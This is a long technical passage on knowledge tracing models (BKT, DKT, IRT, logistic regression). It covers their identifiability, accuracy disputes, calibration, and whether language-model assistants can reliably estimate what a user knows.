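In simulations with such a schedule and perfect readings of k, the formulas recovered the true values to within rounding error. But errors of 0.01 in k produced an 18% error in the recovered values, and errors of 0.02 produced a 75% error. Real students also provide only right and wrong answers, not readings of k.

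Kostanian and Beklaryan then trained the model on ordinary records from 25,000 students on the learning site Junyi, covering 39 topics. The fitted forgetting rates had a correlation of 0.83 with the difficulty of the topics, measured by how often students got them wrong. It would be natural to conclude that the model had discovered that students forget hard topics faster. Four controls told against that conclusion:

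| Control | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the order of each student's answers, then compare the fitted forgetting rates with difficulty | 0.829 (0.845 before shuffling, in the same run) |
| Compare the slip rates from ordinary BKT with difficulty | 0.795 |
| Give the model the real times between answers, then compare its forgetting rates with forgetting measured directly from the data | 0.49 |
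| Repeat the last comparison without the real times | 0.504 |

Shuffling is the most informative of these. Forgetting happens over time, so a real measure of it should stop working when the order of events is shuffled. Shuffling does preserve how often each student got each topic right. The last two rows show that information about when students practised added nothing to the model's estimates of forgetting.

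Difficulty got into the forgetting rate because of how the equation behaves under steady practice. There, k settles at a/(a + Λ), so a higher forgetting rate means a lower level of knowledge and more wrong answers. The fit can therefore account for a hard topic by giving it a high forgetting rate, whether or not anyone forgets it. The records contain some evidence of forgetting, since accuracy fell from 75% after gaps of less than an hour to 59% after gaps of more than thirty days. But only 2.4% of answers came a day or more after the previous one, too few to influence the fit much.

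In a further test, Kostanian and Beklaryan kept the students' real practice schedule but replaced their answers with simulated ones, generated with the same forgetting rate for every topic. The fitted rates still had a correlation of 0.72 with difficulty. The schedule and the structure of the model therefore produce most of the original correlation of 0.83, although the rest is unexplained. A version of the model with one forgetting rate for all topics also predicted the real answers just as accurately.

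To check that the controls did not reject every result, Kostanian and Beklaryan also tried them on simulated students whose practice did include rests and isolated topics. At first the controls detected nothing, because forgetting barely affected the simulated answers. The researchers then chose settings that made forgetting easier to see. With difficulty held constant, the correlation between fitted and true forgetting rates was now 0.40, and shuffling reduced it to 0.03. So a real measurement can pass the shuffle test. But even with a well-designed schedule, the researchers could recover the forgetting rates only roughly from right and wrong answers, far from the exact recovery in the theorem.

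### Three kinds of uncertainty

The dispute ran together several kinds of uncertainty that have different remedies.

| What is uncertain | What would reduce it |
|---|---|
| The model's values, even with unlimited data | A different kind of data, such as sequences instead of averages |
| The model's values, because data are limited | More data of the same kind |
| One person's knowledge, even when the values are known | More evidence from that person |

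A wrong model is a further problem, because its values can be settled completely and still not mean what their names suggest.

A simulation by Pradhan and colleagues shows the difference between the last two rows of the table. They simulated 100 students doing 30 exercises each, removed a fifth of the answers, and fitted a version of BKT with forgetting. The true prior was 0.40, and the fit gave 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.055. Even with about 2,400 answers, the fitted slip and forgetting rates were each more than two standard deviations from their true values.

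The estimated probability that the first simulated student knew the skill was 0.45 before the student had answered anything, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Data from more students would shrink the standard deviation and move the estimate towards 0.40. But 0.40 is still close to even odds, and data from other students, however many, couldn't make it any clearer whether this student knew the skill. One wrong answer from the student lowered the estimate to 0.08.

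An assistant faces all three kinds of uncertainty, and uncertainty about the person arises in every conversation. The user with the slow query used the word "index" correctly once. If that counts as one right answer, Beck and Chang's three sets of values give probabilities of 1, 0.64 and 0.02 that the user knows what an index is. An assistant built on a language model may have no explicit guess rate, but whatever it concludes from the word depends on how often people use the word correctly without understanding it. Nobody has measured that rate for most of the words people use with assistants.

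Records from millions of other users would not necessarily help, because the proof that BKT is identifiable relies on several answers from the same person about the same skill. If each user shows a skill only once, the records give only an average, which either more knowledge or more guessing could explain. Two observations per person are still too few. They have four possible patterns, whose shares must add up to 100%, so they give three independent numbers for estimating four unknown values. Three observations give seven, but a typical conversation is too short to contain three observations of one skill.

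Users also choose what to ask about, so their conversations are much more like Junyi's ordinary records than a schedule designed to determine the model's values. To tell knowledge from lucky wording, an assistant's designers would need information that ordinary conversations don't provide, such as some users' test results or answers to questions chosen for this purpose.

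## What deep knowledge tracing predicts and what it leaves unknown

Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) can go wrong because students don't learn in the way it assumes. Deep knowledge tracing (DKT) makes far fewer assumptions. It uses a neural network to predict a student's next answer from all their earlier ones, with no built-in definition of knowing a skill. *Deep Knowledge Tracing* (Piech, Bassen and colleagues, 2015) reported that DKT predicted answers much better than BKT. Later work narrowed that lead, although neural networks are still among the most accurate models when there is plenty of data. Getting a steady estimate of a student's knowledge from these networks has proved much harder than predicting answers.

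### From an answer to a prediction

Each answer enters the network as a list of zeros with a single 1. The position of the 1 shows both which exercise the student did and whether the answer was right, so a course with M kinds of exercise needs 2M positions. If the database course covered only indexes, query plans and normalization, the list would have six positions. A wrong answer on indexes could be 1 0 0 0 0 0, and a right answer 0 0 0 1 0 0. Piech and colleagues tried encoding the exercise and the answer separately, but the predictions got worse. For courses with very many exercises, they instead gave each combination of exercise and right or wrong answer a shorter list of random numbers.

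The network carries forward a second list of numbers, the hidden state. Piech and colleagues used 200 of them. After each answer, the network combines the answer with the old hidden state to get a new one, and then computes its predictions from that:

h(t) = tanh(A·x(t) + B·h(t − 1) + b)

y(t) = σ(C·h(t) + c)

Here x is the encoded answer, h is the hidden state and y is the list of predictions. A, B and C are tables of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. The function tanh squeezes each number into the range −1 to 1, and σ converts a logit back into a probability. A network that feeds its state back in at each step is called "recurrent". The best version of DKT uses a more elaborate update, long short-term memory (LSTM), in which each number in the hidden state keeps its value until something in the input changes or clears it. Khajah and colleagues compare this to BKT, where a skill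 stays learned once the student has learned it.

DKT outputs the probability of a right answer for each kind of exercise. After a student answers a question on indexes correctly, for example, it might output 0.68 for indexes, 0.45 for query plans and 0.30 for normalization. That one answer can change all three estimates, whereas BKT would change only the estimate for indexes.

Training compares only one of these probabilities with the student's next answer. If the next exercise is on query plans, the loss is −ln(0.45), or 0.80, for a right answer and −ln(0.55), or 0.60, for a wrong one. The predictions for indexes and normalization don't affect the loss at this step, and no part of the loss refers to what the student knows. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the total loss over all students' answers. For 50 skills, Khajah and colleagues count about 250,000 weights, compared with 200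 values in BKT.

Many later models replace the recurrent network with attention, the mechanism that most language models use. *When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?* (Gervet, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) describes how one of them, self-attentive knowledge tracing (SAKT), makes a prediction. It scores how similar the next question is to each earlier answer, averages the earlier answers using those scores as weights, and turns the average into a probability. For a question about indexes, an answer about indexes from thirty exercises ago can therefore count for more than a more recent one about normalization. SAKT makes a new summary of the student for each question instead of carrying a single running summary from step to step.

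### The dispute over the first results

Piech and colleagues tested DKT on records from the mathematics tutor ASSISTments, where it reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.67 for BKT and 0.69 for the best earlier result. On 1.4 million exercises from the learning site Khan Academy, DKT scored 0.85 and BKT 0.68. They also tested a baseline that used only how often students in general got each exercise right. It scored 0.62 on ASSISTments and 0.63 on Khan Academy, only 0.05 below BKT in each case.

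Three groups challenged the comparison in 2016. Xiong and colleagues re-examined the ASSISTments data and, according to Gervet and colleagues, found duplicate rows and discovered that Piech and colleagues had misunderstood the data's format. DKT's lead was smaller once they accounted for this. Duplicates help any model that follows recent answers closely, because it can predict the second copy of an answer by repeating the first.

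Khajah and colleagues found signs that DKT and BKT had been scored differently. Piech and colleagues' code pooled DKT's predictions for all skills before calculating the AUC, while the low figure for BKT looked more like an average of separate AUCs for each skill. Pooling usually gives a higher figure because it also rewards a model for predicting that some skills are harder than others. With pooling, BKT scored 0.73 on ASSISTments instead of 0.67, which removed almost a third of its gap with DKT.

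Adding a forgetting rate to BKT raised its score to 0.83 and removed about half of the original gap. Khajah and colleagues' full version, which also estimates ability and merges skills, did about as well as DKT over four datasets. It scored 0.80 to DKT's 0.75 on simulated students, 0.846 to 0.836 on Spanish exercises, and 0.75 to 0.76 on a college engineering course. They concluded that DKT did well because it was flexible enough to capture simple patterns, such as runs of good or bad answers, not because it had learned a new way to represent knowledge.

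Their ASSISTments figures may be too high, because they split the data the same way as Piech and colleagues, and any duplicate rows would have raised the scores of both BKT with forgetting and DKT.

The third challenge came from an even simpler model. Wilson, Karklin and colleagues (2016), in *Back to the Basics*, compared DKT with item response theory (IRT), a standard method in educational testing. Its basic form has no learning in it at all:

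chance of a right answer = σ(student's ability − question's difficulty)

Wilson and colleagues re-estimated each student's ability after every answer, so their models could respond to new evidence. These models matched or beat DKT on all three datasets. The best model overall also accounted for which questions belonged together.

### Which data favour which model

These groups had each tested different rivals on different data, so Gervet and colleagues ran the main types of model on the same nine datasets. Their strongest classical model was a logistic regression that added up, on the logit scale, the effects of the student's ability, the difficulty of the question and the skill, and the logarithms of how many right and wrong answers the student had given, both overall and on that skill. DKT was the most accurate model on five datasets and logistic regression on four.

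Khajah, in *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery*, later tested new extensions of BKT on eight of the nine. The most successful let guessing, slipping, learning and forgetting all vary with the student, and let guessing and slipping vary with the question too. In this table of AUCs, the BKT figures come from Khajah and the others from Gervet and colleagues:

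| Dataset | Basic BKT | Best extended BKT | Logistic regression | DKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra 2005 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Bridge to Algebra 2006 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| ASSISTments 2009 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| ASSISTments 2012 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| ASSISTments 2015 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| ASSISTments 2017 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Spanish | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
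| Engineering statics | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Extended BKT is within 0.04 of the best model on every dataset except ASSISTments 2017, where it trails by 0.07. In the 2009 row, which covers the records that started the dispute, DKT's score has fallen from 0.86 to 0.76, and its lead over basic BKT has shrunk from 0.19 to 0.05.

The amount of data explains part of the pattern. Gervet and colleagues trained their two leading models, logistic regression and DKT, on growing portions of the records from the Squirrel AI tutoring system. Logistic regression was more accurate below about a million answers, and DKT was more accurate above that. The number of students who have tried each question matters more than the total number of answers, which is why DKT does well on the small engineering course and less well on the much larger Bridge to Algebra data.

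DKT also uses the order of answers better than logistic regression does. On the engineering course and ASSISTments 2017, it beat logistic regression even when Gervet and colleagues trained a separate network for each skill, so that it had no information about the others. On ASSISTments 2012, training separate networks cut DKT's AUC from 0.771 to 0.701, well below logistic regression, so its advantage there must have come from combining skills. Most of DKT's large lead on ASSISTments 2017 came from repeated attempts at the same question. When Gervet and colleagues kept only first attempts, its lead over logistic regression fell from 0.056 to 0.016.

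DKT needs little evidence about a new student, which is the most encouraging result for an assistant. On the Squirrel AI data, it came close to its best accuracy after ten answers, whereas logistic regression took sixty. Piech and colleagues presented DKT as a method that doesn't need experts to label exercises by skill, but Gervet and colleagues found that it works best with those labels. On ASSISTments 2012, its AUC was 0.771 when the input identified the skill and 0.718 when the input identified only the question.

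In *UNVaMP* (2026), Cook, Zerouali and colleagues compared a newer set of models. SAINT is a transformer, the attention-based design behind most language models. Lasso LKT is a logistic regression that automatically selects its inputs from a large set. UNVaMP, the paper's own neural network, has two versions, one of which produces a readable estimate for each skill.

| | ASSISTments 2017 | EdNet | Cloze | Amplify |
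|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 172,200 | 2,085,026 | 45,115 | 7,583,010 |
| BKT | 0.635 | 0.668 | 0.724 | 0.654 |
| SAINT | 0.698 | 0.748 | 0.673 | 0.868 |
| Lasso LKT | 0.732 | 0.761 | 0.846 | 0.810 |
| UNVaMP, unconstrained output | 0.743 | 0.767 | 0.833 | 0.867 |
| UNVaMP, readable output | 0.730 | 0.762 | 0.821 | 0.844 |

EdNet comes from students in South Korea preparing for an English test, Cloze from adults filling in missing words in sentences about statistics, and Amplify from school mathematics. SAINT is nearly the best model on the largest dataset and the worst on the smallest, where even BKT beats it. Luke Eglington worked on both UNVaMP and Lasso LKT, so there is less reason to worry about developers comparing their own model with weak ones, as they often do. In Pavlik and Eglington's *Automated Search Improves Logistic Knowledge Tracing* (2023), automatically chosen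 regressions beat both DKT and SAKT on all three datasets tested, usually with a tiny fraction of the parameters.

Differences of this size may not matter much in practice. Pavlik and Eglington point out that raising the AUC from 0.85 to 0.88 may have almost no benefit if the program would set the same exercises anyway.

### Why a good prediction is not an estimate of knowledge

DKT outputs the chance that a student will answer correctly, not the chance that the student knows the skill. The same prediction for the first exercise would be correct in all three of Beck and Chang's classes, even though the share of students who knew the skill differed greatly between them. With enough data, a network could also learn how the second answer depends on the first in each class. It would then give exactly the right chances for both answers without containing any number that represented knowing the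 skill.

The hidden state doesn't supply that number either. Training doesn't assign a meaning to any of its 200 values, and reordering them along with their weights leaves every prediction unchanged. This ambiguity is much more severe than the one Beck and Chang found in BKT. BKT at least has a value that is meant to represent "knows the skill", so a researcher can check whether it does so in the fitted model. Khajah and colleagues call DKT's parameters "near-impossible to interpret".

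DKT's predictions don't always behave like estimates of knowledge. This matters if someone ignores the hidden state and uses the predicted chance of a right answer as a rough measure of a skill, for example in a tutoring program's skill meter. Yeung and Yeung (2018), in *Addressing Two Problems in Deep Knowledge Tracing via Prediction-Consistent Regularization*, found that DKT's prediction for an exercise can go down after a student gets that exercise right. They also found that predictions for a skill swing up and down from one step to the next, which is not how knowledge usually changes. *Prior Knowledge on the Dynamics of Skill Acquisition Improves Deep Knowledge Tracing* describes a more extreme case, in which the model sometimes rates a student's skill lower after the student solves several problems in a row than it would have if the student had failed them.

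BKT gives this kind of result only when its parameters break the limits that van de Sande derived, which a designer can check before using the model. DKT has no such limits to check, and the fault may appear only for certain sequences of answers.

The loss function is a likely cause, and this is the main hypothesis of *Modifying Deep Knowledge Tracing for Multi-step Problems* (2022). After a student answers an exercise on indexes correctly, the loss includes the new prediction for indexes only if the next exercise is also on indexes. If the next exercise is on query plans, the prediction for indexes can take almost any value at that step without adding to the loss.

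A prediction that falls after a right answer could even be accurate. Suppose a program sets a second exercise on indexes mainly for students whom a teacher has marked as struggling, and the network isn't given the teacher's marks. Students who get a second exercise will then do worse than their first answers suggest, and a network that predicts this has learned a real pattern in how the program assigns exercises. It would still be a mistake to tell a student that a right answer had reduced their knowledge of indexes.

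### Constraining the hidden state

The simplest remedy is to add a penalty for changes between steps. *Survey of Loss Augmented Knowledge Tracing* (2025) gives the general form:

loss = prediction loss + λ × (sum of the changes in the estimated state from each step to the next)

The larger λ is, the more a change has to improve the predictions to outweigh the penalty. Yeung and Yeung used penalties of this kind, and another for failing to reproduce the answer the student had just given. Their network's predictions became steadier and more consistent with the latest answer, and it predicted the next answer as well as before.

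*Deep-IRT* (2019) instead makes the output readable. Its network estimates a student's ability and a question's difficulty, then uses the IRT formula to combine them into a prediction. The network predicted about as well as the one it was based on, and its difficulty estimates agreed with those from conventional methods. But it could still fail to reproduce the answer it had just received. The formula makes the ability estimate readable at any moment, but it doesn't control how the network updates that estimate.

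UNVaMP combines both remedies. A recurrent network keeps a memory of the student's record, and a second network uses that memory and the latest answer to estimate a mean and a variance for each skill. In the readable version, a question's predicted logit is the sum of the student's estimates for the skills it requires, plus a number for how easy the question is. The loss includes a penalty, weighted by β, for the difference between each new estimate and the previous one. If the variance stays the same, this penalty is the squared change in the mean divided by twice the variance, so a confident estimate is harder to move than an uncertain one.

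Cook and colleagues measured how far the estimates moved after each answer, in logits, averaged over all skills:

| β | ASSISTments AUC | ASSISTments movement | Cloze AUC | Cloze movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.736 | 0.418 | 0.815 | 0.322 |
| 0.001 | 0.738 | 0.039 | 0.803 | 0.209 |
| 0.01 | 0.722 | 0.015 | 0.733 | 0.039 |
| 0.1 | 0.703 | 0.007 | 0.713 | 0.017 |

The first two rows for ASSISTments show most clearly that a model can predict accurately without giving stable estimates. The two models predict equally well, but one model's estimates move more than ten times as far as the other's. From a starting prediction of 50%, a movement of 0.418 would raise the prediction to 60%, while one of 0.039 would raise it only to 51%. Comparing the models by AUC alone would give no reason to prefer the steadier one.

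But a steadier estimate can be less accurate. On Cloze, each increase in β made the predictions worse, perhaps because people in that experiment really were learning and forgetting quickly. Cook and colleagues say it is unclear how to weigh smoothness against accuracy. They expect estimates to change a lot at first and then settle, which a single fixed penalty doesn't reflect.

The Cloze data also show that a model can get better at tracking knowledge while its AUC falls. Some participants took their final test days after practising. Without information about elapsed time and other details of the practice, UNVaMP predicted too many right answers on these delayed tests. Adding that information almost eliminated the error but lowered the AUC from 0.810 to 0.803.

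Cook and colleagues tested the estimates against known values by simulating 10,000 students with five skills and 250 answers each. After all 250 answers, UNVaMP estimated the students' true skill levels about as accurately as a conventional model. This test was easier than real teaching because the simulated students never learned anything. The model's uncertainty also shrank faster than its errors over the first few dozen answers, which are the most an assistant ever gets, so the model may have been overconfident at that stage.

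### The same gap in a language model

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text, and later training rewards it for replies that people like or that complete a task. As with DKT, neither goal directly requires a stable estimate of what the user knows, so a model may continue a conversation well without one.

In the slow database query example, an assistant could write a good first reply by recommending an index on the date column and briefly explaining why the existing one doesn't help. That reply would suit many different users, so it is weak evidence that the assistant has worked out what this user knows. If the user then asks a precise question about the query plan, an assistant with a stable estimate of the user's knowledge would stop explaining basic terms. An assistant without one might define "index" two messages later because the user's latest message was short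 and informal, even though each reply could look reasonable when read alone.

This is an argument by analogy, and language models differ from DKT in ways that could matter. They learn from far more varied data, and what people write next depends partly on what they know, so tracking a person's knowledge may well help a model predict text. But the ASSISTments comparison shows that good predictions alone aren't enough to establish whether a model does this, so researchers would have to test the model's estimate of the person's knowledge directly.

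One such test would ask the model, after each message, how likely the user is to know what a query plan is. The estimate shouldn't fall after the user correctly explains one, or change much when the user rewords a question or mentions the weather. The test would also have to check that replies change when the estimate does, because the model might give a sensible estimate when asked but not use it when writing replies.

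A developer could instead build the estimate in, as UNVaMP does, so that every reply must depend on a readable profile of the user. In Cook and colleagues' comparison, the readable version's AUC was only 0.005 to 0.023 lower than the unconstrained version's. But each of their datasets came with a list of 36 to 187 skills and labels showing which skills each question required, and an assistant has neither.

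## Whether the estimated probabilities can be trusted

An assistant that explicitly estimated what a user knows would still need a way to tell how far to trust the estimate. If it gives many users a 70% chance of having a skill, about 70% of them should turn out to have it. This agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration. Most comparisons of knowledge tracing models instead report AUC, which depends only on how a model ranks its predictions.

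Suppose two models each make 400 predictions about answers in the database course, 100 at each of four levels:

| Students actually got right | Model A predicted | Model B predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 out of 100 | 20% | 6% |
| 40 out of 100 | 40% | 31% |
| 60 out of 100 | 60% | 69% |
| 80 out of 100 | 80% | 94% |

Model A is perfectly calibrated. Model B is overconfident, with every prediction too close to 0 or 100%. But both models put the four groups in the same order, so both have an AUC of 0.75. A program that only had to pick out the students who most needed help would do equally well with either. A program that moved students on when their predicted chance of a right answer reached 90% would move nobody on with Model A, but with Model B it would move on the whole top group, who still get one question in five wrong.

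### Measures of calibration

DKT is trained to minimize log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the model predicts a 94% chance of a correct answer, the loss is 0.06 if the student answers correctly and 2.81 if the student answers incorrectly.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is closer to what the table shows. It sorts predictions into bins, takes the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. Here are both measures for the two models and for a third that predicts 50% every time:

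| | AUC | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.75 | 0.587 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.75 | 0.654 | 0.117 |
| Always 50% | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 |

The third model has a perfect ECE, although it has no information about any student. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns more generally that a model can push its ECE towards zero by always predicting the overall average. Log loss doesn't have this weakness because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets its best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. The Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, is also a proper scoring rule.

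ECE can also miss errors that cancel out. If a model predicts 60% for two questions, and students get one right 40% of the time and the other 80%, the errors can cancel because both predictions fall in the same bin. Gervet and colleagues found signs of this in real data. DKT and their logistic regression looked well calibrated when they grouped answers by predicted probability. But when they grouped questions by how often students got them right, both models greatly overestimated students on the hardest questions in ASSISTments 2009 and underestimated them on the easiest.

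Even a perfect model would show part of that second pattern. If only three students try a question and all three fail, a correct estimate of a 40% chance of success looks much too high. On the much larger Squirrel AI data, both models were close to perfectly calibrated.

### Rescaling the predictions

The usual remedy for a model like B is to leave it as it is and adjust its output. Platt scaling does this with two numbers:

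new logit = a × old logit + b

Raising *b* raises every prediction, and lowering *a* pulls them all towards the middle. Designers choose the values that minimize log loss on answers held out of training. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single number, *T*. Setting *T* to 2 turns Model B's predictions into exactly Model A's and cuts the log loss from 0.654 to 0.587.

The AUC stays at 0.75, and no other choice of T or b, or of a positive a, could change it:

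- AUC is the chance that a random right answer has a higher logit, s₁, than a random wrong answer, s₂.
- If a is positive, a·s₁ + b is greater than a·s₂ + b exactly when s₁ is greater than s₂, so every comparison comes out as before.

Temperature scaling is the case where a is 1/T and b is 0. Rescaling can correct a model that is too confident or too optimistic overall, but it can't fix one that doesn't distinguish students who will succeed from those who won't.

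### Errors on individual questions

In *Recovering Stranded Discrimination in Knowledge Tracing*, Yan, Tang and Shimada (2026) studied errors that rescaling does not correct. They used DKT, SAKT and three other neural networks on four sets of school mathematics records. They trained each network on the earliest answers, froze it, used later answers to work out corrections, and tested the corrected predictions on the latest answers.

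The errors they looked for are specific to particular questions. Such errors can arise because some networks treat all questions on a skill alike, or because a question becomes easier or harder after training ends. For example, if one question about query plans is confusingly worded, a network may overestimate everyone's chance of answering it correctly. Lowering the logit for that question alone can move its predictions below those for other questions, which can raise AUC.

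The table shows the average AUC over the five networks after Platt scaling and the gains from two ways of correcting each question. One point is 0.01 AUC.

| Dataset | Median answers per question | AUC after Platt scaling | Gain from simple correction | Gain with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2017 | 48 | 0.681 | 2.5 points | 3.7 points |
| Eedi | 54 | 0.719 | 3.5 points | 3.9 points |
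| ASSISTments 2009 | 3 | 0.678 | 0.0 points | 2.8 points |
| Algebra | 1 | 0.814 | 1.1 points | 1.9 points |

The simple correction matches the predicted success rate on each question to the actual one, provided the question has enough answers. In ASSISTments 2009 very few questions do. The better method corrects every question that has any answers but shrinks the corrections towards zero:

correction = (right answers − predicted right answers) / (1/v + W)

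W measures how much information the answers to the question carry. It is the sum of p(1 − p) over all those answers, where p is the predicted chance of a right answer. The prior variance, v, describes how much the errors are likely to differ between questions, and Yan and colleagues set it to 1. Leaving out the 1/v would remove the shrinkage.

Suppose the network predicts a 70% chance of a correct answer to a question, and the only student who tries it gets it wrong. W is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Without shrinkage, the correction is −0.7/0.21, or −3.3 logits, and the prediction for the next student falls from 70% to 8%. With shrinkage, the correction is −0.7/1.21, or −0.58 logits, and the prediction falls only to 57%. If ten students try the question and four get it right, the answers have about twice the weight of the prior, and the shrunken correction of −3/3.1, or −0.97 logits, lowers the prediction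 to 47%.

Shrinkage helps most on questions with few answers. In ASSISTments 2017 and Eedi, it did about 4 points better than the simple correction on the questions with the fewest answers, but less than 0.3 points better on the questions with the most. When the researchers used unshrunken averages for each question in each period, the log loss on ASSISTments 2009 rose from 0.628 to 0.770, so those corrections were worse than making no correction.

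The gains also depend on what a network already represents. AUC fell in one of the twenty cases, by 0.2 points, on Eedi with a network called AKT, which has separate parameters for each question.

On ASSISTments 2017, choosing between Platt scaling and the shrunken corrections by ECE would have meant choosing the method with worse log loss and AUC. Platt scaling had the lower ECE, at 0.012 against 0.017, but the corrections had a log loss of 0.593 against 0.613 and an AUC 3.7 points higher. The corrections don't always improve log loss. On ASSISTments 2009, it was slightly worse than with Platt scaling, at 0.596 against 0.592.

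Yan and colleagues also tried to follow changes in each question's error over time. This made AUC worse in all twenty combinations of network and dataset, and W explains why. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, n answers carry at most n/4 units of information. The uncertainty in a correction, measured by its standard error, is about 1/√W. With n answers in each of two periods, a change between them is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the estimate moves by at least:

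1.96 × √(1/W₁ + 1/W₂) ≥ 1.96 × √(8/n)

A typical question in ASSISTments 2017 had about 4.8 answers in each of ten periods, so the smallest detectable change between consecutive periods was 2.53 logits, equivalent to going from 50% correct answers to more than 92%. The typical change in the data was only 0.40 logits, and some of that was noise. Yan and colleagues estimate that tracking a drift of 0.05 logits per period would take about 100,000 answers per question.

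### What five answers can show about one person

Yan and colleagues left corrections for individual students to future work, but the limit on information applies to people as well as to questions. Suppose a user answers graded questions about indexes, the difficulty of each question is already known, and the user's ability doesn't change. The next table shows the best case for different numbers of answers. The range is a 95% interval around an estimate of 50%, and the last column assumes a prior variance of 1.

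| Graded answers | Most information possible | Smallest standard error | Range around 50% | Most weight on the person's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.00 logits | 2% to 98% | 20% |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.89 logits | 15% to 85% | 56% |
| 20 | 5 | 0.45 logits | 29% to 71% | 83% |
| 100 | 25 | 0.20 logits | 40% to 60% | 96% |

With five answers, W is at most 5/4, so the standard error is at least 1/√1.25, or 0.89 logits. If the estimate is 50%, an interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side runs from −1.75 to 1.75 logits, or from about 15% to 85%. The person's own answers get a weight of W/(1 + W) = 1.25/2.25, or 56%, and the system's initial assumption about the person gets the other 44%. Using that assumption narrows the range to between 21% and 79%, but the narrower range is reliable only if the assumption suits this person.

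An answer carries the full quarter of a unit only when the person has an even chance of getting the question right. If the person has a 90% chance on each question, five answers together carry 0.45 units and get 31% of the weight. The formulas are also approximate for so few answers, so these ranges are a rough guide.

Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) seems to do far better, but most of its confidence comes from assuming that every student gets either 30% or 95% of questions right. In the database course, it gave a 93% probability that a student knew the skill after five answers, one of them wrong. Five answers are often enough to tell a 30% student from a 95% student, but telling a student who gets 60% right from one who gets 75% right takes many more.

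The user with the slow query has given far fewer than five answers. If their correct use of "index" counted as one graded answer, it should get at most 20% of the weight.

*Knowing When to Defer* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) says that most tracing models don't report how uncertain they are. The researchers estimated the uncertainty of three networks by running each one many times with random parts switched off and measuring how much its predictions varied. Leaving the 20% most uncertain predictions to a teacher raised accuracy on the rest by 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points. The predictions left to the teacher were wrong 1.45 to 1.60 times as often as the rest. Together, these figures imply error rates of nearly 40% for the predictions left to the teacher and about 25% for the rest, so the method finds riskier predictions, but most of those it finds are still right. The tests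 used records from one mathematics site, and the researchers haven't yet tried the method in a classroom.

### Calibration on answers is not calibration on knowledge

Every measure so far compares predictions with students' answers. A model that predicts a 53% chance of a correct answer on the first exercise is perfectly calibrated in all three of Beck and Chang's classes, even though the share of students who know the skill ranges from 1% to 56%. Checking whether estimates of knowledge are calibrated would require knowing how many students really had the skill, which nobody can observe.

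Researchers can check an estimate against evidence other than the exercises that produced it. A post-test measures what students can do without hints or feedback, and a delayed post-test shows whether they can still do it later. Gervet and colleagues suggest that tests before and after a course are the ideal measure of learning, but note that they aren't always available. The Lisp tutor's designers had such tests and used them to discover that their model overestimated students.

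Transfer tasks test the same knowledge in an unfamiliar setting. For the database course, a student might have to decide what to index to speed up a slow query on a hospital's records, and explain why, without a list of columns to choose from. A student who had only learned to pick the last column mentioned in each exercise would do well in the course but fail this task.

Like exercises, delayed tests and transfer tasks produce only answers, which can be guesses or slips. They can't measure what someone knows directly, but they can rule out some ways of succeeding without knowing it. An estimate that predicts performance on exercises, a delayed test and a transfer task is much better evidence of knowledge than one that predicts only the next exercise.

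### Language models' estimates of learners

In several studies from 2025 and 2026, language models predicted how particular people would answer questions. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) measured calibration most directly. Ten university students had solved chemistry problems in a tutoring program while saying their thoughts aloud. For each of 630 steps, GPT-4.1 estimated the probability that the student would get the step right. In one condition it was given only the student's last remark, and in the other it was also given the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback.

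| GPT-4.1 saw | Average prediction | Steps students got right | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last remark | 69% | 36% | 0.53 |
| The last remark and the context | 83% | 36% | 0.57 |

More context made the model slightly better at ranking the steps, but it also made the model overestimate students' chances of success by much more. Its predictions were fairly consistent when the researchers repeated the test, so random variation doesn't explain the error. Platt scaling could bring the average prediction down to 36%, but it would leave the AUC barely above chance. When GPT-4.1 saw only the last remark and had to answer yes or no instead of giving a probability, it predicted success on 42% of steps, which is much closer to the actual rate.

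*FoundationalASSIST* (2026) is a far larger test. It gave four language models the full text of 50 to about 400 earlier problems and answers from each of 500 school students, then had them predict whether the student would get another problem right. Their AUCs were between 0.51 and 0.56, and longer histories didn't help. Llama-3.3 predicted correctly on 85% of the problems students got right but only 13% of those they got wrong, which the paper calls an optimism bias.

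The test's design explains some of this. Where possible, the researchers picked one right and one wrong answer from each run of ten problems, so that strong and weak students both got about half of the chosen problems right. This removed much of the information a student's record normally provides, so the AUCs aren't comparable with those of DKT on ordinary data. The selection also lowered the share of right answers from 61.5% to 51.3%. The published accuracies imply that GPT-OSS-120B predicted success about 62% of the time, which is almost exactly the share of right answers before the selection.

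Llama-3.3 predicted success about 86% of the time, but that doesn't prove it was overconfident. A model that gave every student a 60% chance of success would output "yes" every time if its only options were "yes" and "no". Measuring calibration requires probabilities, which this test didn't collect.

Two other comparisons found that specialized tracing models predict students' answers better than language models do. *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (Abboud, 2026) reports this for several language models. In *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025), DKT reached an AUC of 0.83, and a language model trained on the same task scored about 6% lower. The language model made larger errors early in a student's record. Its estimates of mastery were also unstable, and some moved in the wrong direction after an answer.

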